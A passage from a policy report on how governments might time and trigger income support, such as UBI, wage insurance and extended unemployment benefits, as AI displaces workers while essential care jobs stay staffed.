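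Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also favor a temporary tax on robots. The best rate in their model falls to zero as displaced generations retire, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) note in *The AI Layoff Trap*. But Beraja and Zorzi point out that the argument for this tax depends on the government wanting to redistribute income. Lehr and Restrepo (2022), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also support temporary taxes on new technology and on imports, to give workers time to adjust.

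Slower automation would help essential employers recruit displaced workers, because nursing colleges can train a steady flow of people more easily than a sudden wave. But a hospital that is short of staff today would get fewer applicants if offices kept their clerks for longer. A tax on automation should exempt equipment for jobs that employers cannot fill, because it would otherwise make patient lifts and harvesting machines more expensive.

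Cash addresses the clerk's borrowing problem more directly than a tax does, and it helps her most in the first years after she loses her job. This is a good reason to pay displaced workers promptly, but not to pay people who still have their jobs.

### Would a UBI change how much firms automate?

*The AI Layoff Trap* describes a different reason for too much automation. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces staff with AI, it keeps all the savings while its competitors bear most of the lost sales. In the basic model:

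share of tasks automated = (saving per task − the firm's own share of lost sales) ÷ difficulty of automating further tasks

In one of the paper's numerical cases, a task costs $1 with a human worker and 30 cents with AI, so a firm saves 70 cents by automating it. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers spend half their income in this sector. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by 35 cents. With seven firms, each firm loses only 5 cents of that. With the difficulty term set to $1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. If all seven decided together, they would count the full 35 cents, automate only 35 percent of their tasks, and all make more profit.

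A UBI does not change this calculation. It gives the same amount to people with and without jobs, so each layoff removes as much spending as before. Firms would sell more overall but automate at the same rate. Wage insurance has a different effect because only people who lose their jobs receive it. If it raised the share of pay they recover from 30 to 65 percent, each automated task would cost the sector 17.5 cents instead of 35. Firms would automate 67.5 percent of tasks, slightly more than before, but the share that is best for them jointly would rise by more, to 52.5 percent, so the excess would be half as large.

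Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation removes the whole excess. In this case the tax would be 30 cents per automated task. The government would have to know how much each firm automates, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest it could estimate roughly from payroll records and audits of firms' purchases.

They warn against applying their result to every kind of UBI. One important limitation is that workers in their model never work less because of the payment. If a UBI made workers scarcer and raised wages by 5 percent, AI would save 75 cents per task, and firms in the example would automate about 70 percent of tasks instead of 65. An early UBI could therefore speed up displacement in offices, but in home care, where no machine can do the job, a raise would help employers keep staff.

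In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model firms such as law offices and design studios, which earn more on each sale if they keep a human team but have to pay the team even when business is slow. If most local firms keep their teams, there are enough customers to support them all, but if most automate, sales fall and no firm can afford to rebuild a team on its own. In the model, payments from firms that automated to firms that kept their teams can restore the outcome in which most firms keep a team, and the payments can end once the teams are back.

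A nationally funded UBI that raised spending in a struggling town might slow automation there, because a busier market favors keeping staff. Timing would matter, since Banerjee and Wang find that rebuilding is no longer worth the cost once too few teams remain. But they assume that other income never makes anyone less willing to take a job, so we cannot tell from their model whether the same money would leave a nursing home short of staff.

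### When to tax AI and subsidize manual work

A short paper from March 2026 seems to support helping essential workers directly. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide people into those suited to cognitive work and those suited to manual work. They conclude that if AI lowers cognitive wages so far that cognitive workers consider manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidize manual work. Adding a UBI does not change this conclusion.

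The proof relies on a somewhat different condition from the one in this summary. Nobody in the model can change type, but one group may gain by working and earning only as much as the other, to receive that group's more favorable tax treatment. The case for subsidizing manual work requires manual workers to have this incentive, which is most likely if they have become the better-paid group. The subsidy brings more manual work into the market, which lowers manual workers' wage advantage and weakens the incentive.

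Before that point, the same model implies the opposite policy of subsidizing AI and cognitive work. Home care aides in the United States still earn about a quarter less than administrative assistants, so the condition does not seem to hold for them. Truck drivers and nurses earn more than administrative assistants, but less than many programmers and lawyers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by the same team, suggests that manual workers could gain for a while if robots remain scarce after AI has learned most cognitive work. Until then, a subsidy for care work needs a different justification, such as the harm to patients when nobody provides care.

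### The case for waiting

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Juelfs argue that targeted benefits are better than a UBI as long as most people can earn a living. They calculate that $1,000 a month for every American would have used almost all federal revenue. If machines made human labor nearly worthless, most people would need support, and there would be little point in checking who qualified.

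They would still start a small UBI now and let it grow with the part of national income that does not come from work. If national income doubled and that part rose from 40 to 60 percent, the payment would triple. This sets up the system early and leaves most of the spending for later. But software profits could triple the payment while hospitals still needed as many nurses as before.

Korinek and Juelfs also consider who should stop working first as machines produce more. They would start with the people whose work is least productive and who enjoy it least. This would be dangerous advice if governments judged productivity by pay, because low public funding can hold down an aide's wage even when her patients depend on her. The model does allow for work that benefits others more than the wage reflects, and for such work Korinek and Juelfs recommend a subsidy equal to the extra benefit. Their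 examples are social connections and political stability, but the same reasoning applies to patients' safety.

They see no inefficiency when someone quits after receiving a UBI, since quitting shows that the job was not worth doing at that wage. They also show that payments raise wages by making workers scarcer. Both points are reasonable where wages can rise, but not where public funding holds wages fixed.

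Another reason to wait is that AI profits might eventually pay for a UBI. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, which would cost about 11 percent of GDP. AI would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, by about 2031 if it doubled every two years, by about 2038 if it doubled every five years, and by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

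These dates are unreliable because the government would collect too little revenue. Nayebi assumes that operating costs take roughly half of the income from AI capital and that the government collects about 14.5 percent of the rest. Even if the income before costs equaled all of GDP, the government would receive only about 7 percent of GDP (0.145 × 0.5), less than the 11 percent it needs.

Nayebi also considers a public share of one-third, which lowers the threshold to about three times earlier productivity. This is at least possible, but it would require AI capital to earn about two-thirds of GDP (0.11 ÷ (0.33 × 0.5) = 0.67). A UBI funded this way would need a much larger public share and an economy in which most income no longer came from work.

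Even then, the country could still need carers. Nayebi assumes that machines can never do some tasks, such as hands-on care for the elderly. The model also fixes the amount of human work, so nobody in it quits when the UBI arrives. It therefore can't show whether a country that can afford the payment could also staff its hospitals while paying it.

Growth may not bring in the money automatically either. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European Union countries, which tax labor more heavily than capital and fund most health care and education publicly. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger, yet budget deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of the economy if public services keep up with demand. Deficits rise because income shifts from wages to more lightly taxed capital, while care and teaching still need many workers.

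If governments held public services at their old level, deficits would fall by 1.5 percent of the economy instead. That saving could fund income support, but only by denying people the extra care they would want as they became richer. Bastani and colleagues also assume that nobody becomes unemployed and that cash benefits grow only as fast as the economy, so large payments to displaced workers would widen the deficit further. A government that plans to wait for growth therefore needs to change its taxes first. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption at first and autonomous AI systems later.

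### The case for starting early

Waiting is hardest on people with little to live on in the meantime. A UBI that starts in 2035 would come too late to prevent a family from losing its house in 2029. Korinek and Juelfs note that the wealth of the median American family equals only about two years of its income, and much of that is usually in a home. A 23-year-old who hasn't found a first job may have neither savings nor unemployment benefits.

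Early action may also be politically easier. Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that working people won welfare states partly because they could stop production by striking. As AI replaces more of them, they lose that power just when they need new institutions. Tax revenue from wages also falls, so governments may cut spending instead of introducing a basic income. Sterri contrasts this with Steven Pinker's more optimistic view that countries spend more on social protection as they get richer.

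Sterri's argument is strongest for a world in which machines can do nearly everything. During the transition, nurses, drivers and power line crews could gain bargaining power because employers would depend on them more. But they might use it to win higher pay for themselves rather than payments for laid-off analysts. Displaced workers could still vote, although Sterri doubts that they would unite behind a basic income.

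Governments also need time to build a payment system. Administrative limits kept employed people out of Finland's experiment and led Iran to pay almost everyone. The United States added its supplement to unemployment benefits within weeks of the pandemic's start, but it used an existing system and missed people who did not qualify. This is a reason to prepare early by setting up a register of recipients and a way to pay them, but large payments need not start on the first day.

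### Which assumptions decide the timing

Who receives the payments matters more than when they start. In the two-sector example, paying $12,000 a year to all 100 workers costs $1.2 million and leads 0.8 people to leave essential jobs. Paying the same amount to only the 8 displaced workers costs $96,000 and leads no one to leave essential jobs, because no essential worker receives it. These payments can therefore begin as soon as the first office worker loses her job, though they may make displaced workers slower to accept care jobs, especially if they lose the money when they start work. Most arguments for acting early support paying displaced workers, while most arguments for waiting are about paying everyone.

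The best time to start a universal payment depends largely on whether employers can raise wages for essential jobs. If every 1 percent raise attracts 1 percent more staff, a 4 percent raise fills the gap in the example, even if AI has displaced nobody. If staff respond as weakly as the veterans' hospital nurses did in the short run, filling the gap would take a 40 percent raise. An early UBI would therefore be much riskier in nursing than in jobs that people can learn in a few weeks.

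If wages cannot rise, the payment has to wait until enough displaced workers move into essential jobs. Nobody knows what share will do so. If one in ten does, 8 percent of the workforce in the example would have to lose their jobs to AI before a full payment is safe. If one in fifty does, the figure rises to 40 percent, and waiting that long would leave a very large number of people without support.

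Paying too early is also easier to correct than paying too late. If a small universal payment draws too many people out of care work, the government can hold the payment at that level while it raises care wages, although cutting it may be difficult, as Iran's president found. If a government pays too late, it cannot give families back the years they spent in poverty. Governments can best manage these risks by supporting displaced workers promptly and starting any universal payment small, then increasing it only as essential employers replace the people who leave.

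## What signal should start, raise and end the payments?

A government that plans to start payments small and raise them later has to decide when to make each increase. Congress could vote on each one, or it could write a trigger into law. A trigger is a preset value of a statistic, such as an unemployment rate of 6 percent, at which a policy automatically starts, grows or stops.

Dynan and colleagues consider whether Congress should wait until AI's effects are clear or pass a law now that starts extra help for displaced workers if unemployment stays above a set level. Waiting would let Congress aim its response at the harm that actually appears. But collecting and understanding data takes time, and politicians then need more time to agree. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the debate about helping them came after the damage was deep. Waiting could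 also close off some policies, because people who have grown rich from AI may be able to block new taxes. Dynan and colleagues warn that an unemployment trigger may not work as planned either, and they do not estimate what a mistake would cost.

### The proposals so far

Anthropic made the unemployment rate the main trigger in its June 2026 policy framework. The company would itself pay some of the taxes the framework discusses. At about 5 percent unemployment, close to today's level, Anthropic proposes giving Americans investment accounts, partly filled with shares in AI companies. Those accounts take years to grow, so they would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. At about 10 percent, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer, and people who have used up their benefits or have searched for a first job without success would get monthly payments. The payments would be larger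 for those who take jobs in short-staffed fields such as care. Above "historical peaks", Anthropic would consider lasting income support for a large part of the workforce. One option is UBI, which it does not yet recommend.

The gaps between these levels are wide. At 8 percent unemployment, almost 14 million Americans would be out of work, and Anthropic does not say what should happen at that point. "Historical peaks" could mean 14.8 percent, the rate in April 2020, or about 25 percent, the rate in 1933.

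Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" in April while running for the US House. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a policy memo that describes direct payments "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". Bores promises "clear economic triggers" in Semafor, but a law would have to define "meaningfully" with a number.

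Part of the money would come from warrants, according to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If an AI company's shares trade at $100 and the government can buy them at $300, the warrant brings in nothing unless the price passes $300. The government would therefore collect most when AI companies are extremely successful. But if competition makes AI cheap, it could displace many workers without making any one company very profitable. The warrants might then be worthless just when people needed the payments.

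A bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas would use the unemployment rate to set a tax instead of a payment. While unemployment is 5 percent or less, large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell (tokens are the small units of text that AI models process) or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would create jobs in fields such as housing and elder care (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

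At the starting rate of 3 percent, each $10 billion of AI revenue would bring in $300 million, enough for 6,000 jobs at $50,000 each. If unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work. Employing all of them at the starting rate would require more than $14 trillion of AI revenue, so the rate would have to rise very steeply. The tax would start only a year after the bill became law, as PolicyRisk notes. If Congress passed it in the middle of a surge in layoffs, the money would come late.

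Two senators have drafted triggers for other kinds of support. Ron Wyden of Oregon wants longer unemployment benefits in downturns and an allowance for gig workers and others the current system leaves out, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026) reports that Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted "an automatic, whole of government response" to high unemployment.

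| Proposal | Trigger | What people would get | Funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks | Investment accounts, then longer benefits and monthly relief, then lasting income support | New taxes on capital, consumption or AI use are candidates at the highest level | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Bores | AI "meaningfully displaces" workers | Direct payments to Americans, plus training | Token tax, warrants and other tax changes | Campaign proposal, April 2026 |
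| Casar | Unemployment above 5% raises the tax rate | Publicly funded jobs | Tax on AI tokens or revenue | House bill, introduced in August 2026 |
| Wyden | Benefits last up to 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment | Unemployment benefits, a jobseeker's allowance and support during retraining | A separate draft would tax data centers | Senate draft, October 2026 |
| Schatz | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | A federal response across agencies | A separate draft would tax AI companies' revenue | Senate draft, reported in March 2026 |
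| Dynan and colleagues | A preset unemployment rate or capital share of income | Help for displaced workers, or public ownership of shares | Left open | Suggestion in a research paper, July 2026 |

None of these proposals is law. The House sent Casar's bill to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, considers Wyden's draft unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse then.

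Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed payments with no unemployment trigger. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay out 5 percent of its value, so the payments would rise and fall with share prices.

### Why Extended Benefits start late

The United States has used an unemployment trigger since 1970. Its Extended Benefits program normally adds 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Under the standard trigger, a state's insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks must be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

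Several features make the program slow to start and quick to stop:

- The insured rate covers only people who receive regular benefits. It leaves out graduates looking for a first job and most gig workers. People who use up their benefits also drop out of it, so a long slump can lower the statistic while they are still out of work. In 2009, total unemployment reached 10 percent, but the insured rate peaked at only about 5 percent.
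- If unemployment stays high for two years, it is no longer 20 percent above its earlier level, and the extra weeks can end while jobs are still scarce.
- States may choose to add a trigger based on total unemployment of 6.5 percent. Many have not, partly because states normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks.
- Once the extra weeks end, a state has to wait at least 13 weeks before it can start them again.

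Congress has therefore had to create emergency programs in recent downturns, as NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* points out. A 2025 bill, which Wyden's new draft builds on, would fix most of these faults. The federal government would pay the whole cost, and 13 extra weeks would start once total unemployment averaged 5.5 percent over three months. The extra weeks would rise to 26 at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Sen. Bennet's office. If unemployment then fell, people already receiving the extra weeks could finish them. Congress.wiki shows no progress on the bill since its introduction in July 2025.

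### The Sahm rule

The same bill would also start extra benefits through a faster trigger, the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed in 2019 for automatic payments to households in recessions. The rule is met when the latest three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. In past data, it identifies every American recession since 1970 within a few months of its start. It was also met in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen without a wave of layoffs because immigration had added job seekers faster than employers were hiring them.

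The rule works well for a sudden shock but badly for a slow one. If unemployment rises by 0.4 points a year, the gap never reaches half a point, even though unemployment is 4 points higher after ten years. The rule is also a poor guide to when payments should end. If unemployment jumped to 10 percent and stayed there, the gap would close in a little over a year, because the earlier, lower figures would have dropped out of the comparison.

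The table shows how long different triggers would take to activate if unemployment rose from 4.1 percent, its level in October 2026. It assumes that the insured unemployment rate is half the total rate, as in 2009, and leaves out the time officials need to publish figures and send money.

| Trigger | Unemployment rises 1 point a quarter | Unemployment rises 0.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | 3 months | Never |
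| Average of 5.5% over three months (2025 bill) | 6 months | About 3.5 years |
| Above 5.5% for two quarters (Schatz) | 9 months | About 4 years |
| Extended Benefits, optional trigger of 6.5% | 9 months | About 6 years |
| 10% (Anthropic's middle level) | 18 months | About 15 years |
| Extended Benefits, standard trigger | 19 months | Never |

A law can combine triggers so that one covers another's weakness. In the 2025 bill, the Sahm condition would catch a sudden rise in unemployment and the 5.5 percent condition would catch a slow one.

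### Which statistics would work

A good signal should arrive quickly, respond to displacement more than to other events, and be hard to manipulate. It should also count people whom employers never hired, because AI has so far mainly reduced the hiring of young workers.

| Signal | Delay | Possible cause of a false alarm | Who could manipulate it | Does it include people never hired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
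| Unemployment rate | About a week after the month ends | An ordinary recession | Hardly anyone | Only while they look for work |
| Labor force participation (having a job or looking for one) | About a week after the month ends | An aging population, longer education | Hardly anyone | Yes, once they stop looking |
| Hiring of young people | A month or more | High interest rates, earlier overhiring | Employers, slightly | Yes |
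| Vacancies by sector | About five weeks | Changes in public funding | Employers, by posting or withdrawing advertisements | No |
| Labor's share of income | A month or more after the quarter ends, with later revisions | A boom in profits for other reasons | Business owners, by taking their pay as profit | Only indirectly |
| AI use | Days, if companies report it | Heavy use without job losses | AI companies and their customers | No |

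The unemployment rate is a fast signal and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI lowers the number of workers by 6 percent over thirty years. Labor force participation falls by 4 points, while unemployment rises by only 2. That would raise unemployment from today's rate to about 6 percent, too low to set off Anthropic's 10 percent trigger. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets no trigger values for them.

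The participation rate falls whenever more people retire. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job largely avoids this problem. The same measure for people aged 20 to 24 who are not in education would help detect graduates who cannot find a first job. Governments already collect the data for both in their monthly household surveys.

Youth hiring would give the earliest warning, but also the most false alarms. In Canada, it fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a trigger based on total youth hiring could have started payments for reasons that had little to do with AI. A fall in youth hiring is a better signal for starting training programs or more detailed data collection than for starting large payments.

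Labor's share of American income fell substantially between 2000 and the early 2010s, before modern AI. If Congress had tied the payments to this measure in 1999, they might have started a decade too early. The measure is more useful for deciding when the government should start buying shares, which is how Dynan and colleagues would use it. A mistake there would do less harm, because the government could sell the shares again.

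AI use is the least reliable of these signals. A software company might double its token purchases because its programmers are building more products, without dismissing anyone. Casar expects companies to try to game token counts and would measure computing power as well. Even accurate figures would measure only how much AI people use, which makes AI use a reasonable thing to tax but a bad way to decide when workers need money.

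### Why it is hard to prove that AI took a job

Congress could pay each person who loses a job to AI instead of tying payments to national statistics. Officials would then have to decide what caused each job loss.

Suppose an insurance company dismisses 100 claims staff just after installing an AI system. It has also lost a large customer, and would have dismissed 40 people even without the AI system. AI therefore caused 60 of the job losses, but nobody can say which 60. In practice, nobody knows the figure of 40 either, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI.

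Other workers would have even less chance of proving their case. If a rival insurer uses AI to cut its prices and takes the company's customers, the company may dismiss staff without having used AI itself. The café downstairs may then close because it has lost its lunch trade. A graduate whom the company would otherwise have hired has no dismissal to point to.

Tying money to whether AI caused a job loss would also change what people report. Rep. Foushee's office (2026) cites 54,694 job losses in 2025 in which AI was a stated factor, about 5 percent of the 1.1 million layoffs employers announced that year. Employers would probably blame AI less often if doing so raised their taxes, while dismissed workers would have a reason to blame it more often to qualify for payments.

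The United States has tried something similar for trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers could get training, longer benefits and, from age 50, wage insurance if federal investigators found that trade had caused their job losses. Some investigators were much more lenient than others, and cases were assigned to them partly by chance. Benjamin Hyman, whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, used those differences to measure the program's effects. It will be harder to identify job losses caused by AI, because customs records track imports and there is no comparable record of AI use. The program's authorization lapsed, and people who lost jobs after June 2022 cannot join it.

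As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest using signs that an official can check, such as a mass layoff, falling employment in the person's occupation, or a large drop in pay at the next job. A claims clerk would qualify if the number of claims clerks was falling, whatever the reason. This would include some people whom AI did not affect, but no one would have to establish the cause. It would still miss people who had never been hired.

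### A payment that rises with unemployment

The proposals mostly work in steps, so a tiny change in a statistic can start or stop a whole program. The monthly unemployment rate comes from a survey with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. A reading of 10.0 percent might really be 9.8. A payment that rises in a straight line makes such errors much less important. For example, it could start at 5 percent unemployment and reach its maximum at 10 percent:

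monthly payment = $200 × (unemployment rate − 5), up to $1,000

This gives $200 a month at 6 percent and $600 at 8 percent. An error of 0.2 points changes the payment by only $40.

Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose unemployment rises by one point a quarter to 10 percent and then falls at the same speed. The last column shows what people get if the payment is always based on unemployment six months earlier.

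| Month | Unemployment | Payment without delay | Payment with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | 6% | $200 | $0 |
| 6 | 7% | $400 | $0 |
| 9 | 8% | $600 | $200 |
| 12 | 9% | $800 | $400 |
| 15 | 10% | $1,000 | $600 |
| 18 | 9% | $800 | $800 |
| 21 | 8% | $600 | $1,000 |
| 24 | 7% | $400 | $800 |
| 27 | 6% | $200 | $600 |
| 30 | 5% | $0 | $400 |
| 33 | 5% | $0 | $200 |

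If each amount lasts three months, a recipient gets $15,000 in total with or without the delay. But the delay moves $5,400 of it from the months when jobs are disappearing to the months when employers are hiring again. That hurts families, who may have lost their homes by then, and essential employers. A nursing home would have to compete for workers against the largest payment while unemployment was falling, and against a $400 payment after the labor market had fully recovered.

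Most of a six-month delay comes from choices governments can change. Averaging over three months makes the figure about a month older, and waiting for two full quarters takes six months. If officials used the latest monthly rate and paid within a month, the payment would lag by only about $67 during the rise.

The cost depends mainly on who gets the money. Sending $1,000 a month to every American adult, roughly 270 million people, would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Sending it only to the unemployed, about 17 million people at 10 percent unemployment, would cost about $205 billion.

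### Adding a test of care vacancies

Unemployment can be high while care homes are still short of staff, so a government might add a second condition, that the payment rises only if care vacancies are below a set limit. In an illustrative region, 600 of 10,000 care jobs are vacant, and the payment rises by $200 only if fewer than 700 were vacant in the previous quarter. Every adult receives the payment. Each $200 increase leads 140 care workers to leave, a rate close to the 7 percent response to $1,000 a month in the best evidence for low-income households. Each quarter, 50 displaced workers take care jobs.

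| Month | Unemployment | Payment without the test | Vacant care jobs | Payment with the test | Vacant care jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $0 | 600 | $0 | 600 |
| 3 | 6% | $200 | 690 | $200 | 690 |
| 6 | 7% | $400 | 780 | $400 | 780 |
| 9 | 8% | $600 | 870 | $400 | 730 |
| 12 | 9% | $800 | 960 | $400 | 680 |
| 15 | 10% | $1,000 | 1,050 | $600 | 770 |

After 15 months, the test has prevented 280 vacancies, and everyone gets $400 a month less. If 150 displaced workers joined each quarter instead of 50, vacancies would fall and the test would never hold the payment back.

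Losing $400 hardly matters to an engineer who still has a job, but a displaced clerk could lose her apartment as a result. The test should therefore apply only to payments that go to everyone. Support for people who have lost their jobs can follow the unemployment rate or start when each person loses their job.

Vacancies are also a risky measure. A government that underfunds care homes would keep vacancies high and so also spend less on the payments. If a care home closed a ward and withdrew its job advertisements, vacancies would fall while patients waited longer. The main national survey of American job openings combines hospitals, nursing homes and childcare in one category, so it would not show where the shortage is. Hours of care per resident would be a better measure for nursing homes, which must already report their staffing to the federal government from payroll records.

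### Should AI get its own program at all?

Martha Gimbel, who heads the Budget Lab at Yale University, argues for simple policies in her 2025 essay, *Don't Get Fancy with Your Labor Market Fixes for AI*. Dynan and colleagues cite it for the advantages of ordinary unemployment insurance. The program already exists, and no one has to establish why a person lost a job. Eligibility also depends on the person's own job loss rather than on the unemployment rate. Someone whom AI displaces while unemployment is below 5 percent can claim benefits within weeks, but would get nothing from the straight-line schedule.

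This is a strong argument against a separate program for victims of AI. But unemployment insurance needs to be improved before it can support them adequately. It typically replaces about half of a worker's former pay for 26 weeks, and changing occupation can take longer. It also excludes people who have never had a job. The 2025 Senate bill would offer them $250 a week for 26 weeks while they looked for work. That is about $1,080 a month, slightly more than OpenResearch's trial paid, and recipients would lose it when they found a job.

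Solon and Gramm, who fear that safety nets leave workers idle, would object to extending benefits. Dynan and colleagues cite research that gives them some support, finding that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay when their benefits are about to run out. An automatic extension therefore delays the point at which a former clerk might consider a job in a nursing home. But Anthropic cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

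A payment that grows with unemployment might also increase unemployment, which would raise the payment further. Suppose AI pushes unemployment to 7 percent, and a payment of $1,000 a month would add 1 percentage point. At 7 percent the schedule pays $400 a month, which adds 0.4 points and so raises the payment again. Unemployment settles at 7.5 percent and the payment at $500. The payment would keep rising to its maximum only if $1,000 a month added 5 points or more, and none of the evidence on guaranteed incomes suggests an effect that large.

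The objection is harder to answer if displacement is permanent. Unemployment might then stay high for decades, and a payment meant to be temporary would never end. Anthropic acknowledges that some support designed for a short shock could do harm in that case, because it ties people's income to jobs that will not return. As benefits are extended, Anthropic would move everyone toward the same basic amount instead of a share of their old pay. A government could also require a fresh vote after, say, three years at the maximum, so that politicians had to decide whether the change was permanent.

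### Can payment systems keep up?

A fast trigger achieves little if the money takes months to arrive. In 2020, many states ran unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems that struggled with the number of claims. Anthropic notes that these states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud alone cost $100 billion to $135 billion.

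Weak systems also help explain why pandemic benefits often exceeded people's old pay. Congress chose a flat supplement of $600 a week largely because many states could not quickly calculate a different amount for each worker. If states had been able to replace, say, 90 percent of each person's pay, nobody would have lost money by going back to work.

Payments to nearly everyone were much faster. The tax authority sent its first pandemic checks by direct deposit about two weeks after Congress approved them, because it already had bank details for millions of taxpayers and did not have to ask who had lost a job. It was slower to reach people too poor to file a tax return, who needed the money most. Simplicity is therefore a reason to use a universal payment in an emergency, even though paying only displaced workers costs far less and keeps essential workers in their jobs.

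Better systems would reduce that conflict. If employers reported pay monthly instead of quarterly, officials could see within weeks that someone's wages had stopped. The straight-line schedule is easy to run because everyone who qualifies gets the same amount, so officials have to change only one number each month. Gig workers would remain difficult because, as Dynan and colleagues point out, it is hard even to define when they are unemployed. The task is larger in much of the world, where countries would have to build a way to identify and pay people before a trigger would be useful. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of people have any form of social protection.

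## How can essential jobs be kept filled while incomes are protected?

Even a well-timed guaranteed income gives some aides and nurses a reason to leave. Delaying it until every ward has enough staff would hurt people who have lost their jobs. The alternative is to support incomes and make essential jobs more attractive at the same time. Most of the evidence on how to make these jobs more attractive comes from nursing homes and child care centers, where pay is low and staff leave quickly. It offers little information about paramedics or power line crews.

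### Pay floors

A minimum wage for care work rewards people only for the hours they work in it. *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability* (Ruffini, 2020), an early version of a study published in 2022, used 25 years of minimum wage changes to compare nursing homes in neighboring counties. When the minimum wage rose by 10 percent, nursing assistants' earnings rose by only 1.2 to 2 percent, since many already earned more than the minimum. Homes did not employ significantly fewer low-paid workers, and there was only suggestive evidence that fewer of them left. Deaths in nursing homes fell by a little over 3 percent, or at least 15,000 a year nationwide.

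About three-quarters of the extra revenue per resident came from higher prices for people who paid for their own care, and the rest came from admitting more of them and fewer people on Medicaid. A pay floor without extra public money can therefore keep aides in their jobs while making it harder for poor people to find a place. In Britain, where homes have less freedom to raise prices, research that Ruffini cites found that inspectors recorded more violations after the minimum wage rose.

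Minnesota is now trying a minimum wage specific to nursing homes, set by a labor standards board it created in 2023. Operators say the board's minimum wages could force some homes to close, according to Axios' *Minnesota nursing homes raise concerns over new wage laws* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Minnesota raises nursing home minimum wages* reports that the legislature has appropriated extra money and that industry associations have sued to dissolve the board. The board approved the minimum in April 2024, and federal approval came in August 2026. If a guaranteed income drew aides away within a few months, a minimum wage that took more than two years would come far too late, so a government that plans to pay everyone should begin raising care wages first.

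Warnings of closures deserve some skepticism. Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2026 study of state rules that set minimum staffing levels between 2010 and 2023. The study found that nursing homes hired more staff and that the rules had little effect on closures. But aides weren't receiving an unconditional $1,000 a month in those years. A staffing rule requires homes to look for workers without increasing the number of people who want the job.

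### Paying people to stay

Four careful studies have tested extra pay for child care teachers. Hospitals also depend on these teachers, because a nurse with a toddler can't take a shift if the child care center has closed a classroom. Three of the studies are randomized trials: *The Effects of Financial Incentives on Teacher Turnover in Early Childhood Settings* (Bassok, Doromal and colleagues, 2021), *Impact Evaluation of a Randomized Child Care Teacher Pay Increase in Louisiana* (Thibodeaux, Mills and Barnes, 2026), and MDRC's *Evaluation of the Colorado Child Care Assistance Program Teacher Salary Increase Pilot*. The fourth, Mathematica's *Jobs in the Balance* (2026), compares Washington, DC, with a synthetic version of the city, as researchers did for Alaska.

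| Place | Extra pay | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, child care centers | Up to $1,500 for staying | 8 months | 15% left, against 30% without the bonus |
| Louisiana | $2,080 a year, or 10% of pay | 2 years | About 48% left in every group |
| Colorado | Raises toward a local living wage | 2 years | 44% left, against 47% without the raise |
| Washington, DC | $10,000 to $14,000 a year at first | 3 years | About 11% more people in the occupation |

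In 2019, Fairfax County, Virginia, could not fund retention bonuses for teachers at every site that wanted them, so it chose sites by lottery. Teachers at the chosen sites received up to $1,500 if they kept working there for at least 30 hours a week. Among assistant teachers in child care centers, the lowest-paid group, 16 percent left within eight months, compared with 40 percent at sites without the bonus. In public schools, where pay was higher, nearly everyone stayed with or without the bonus.

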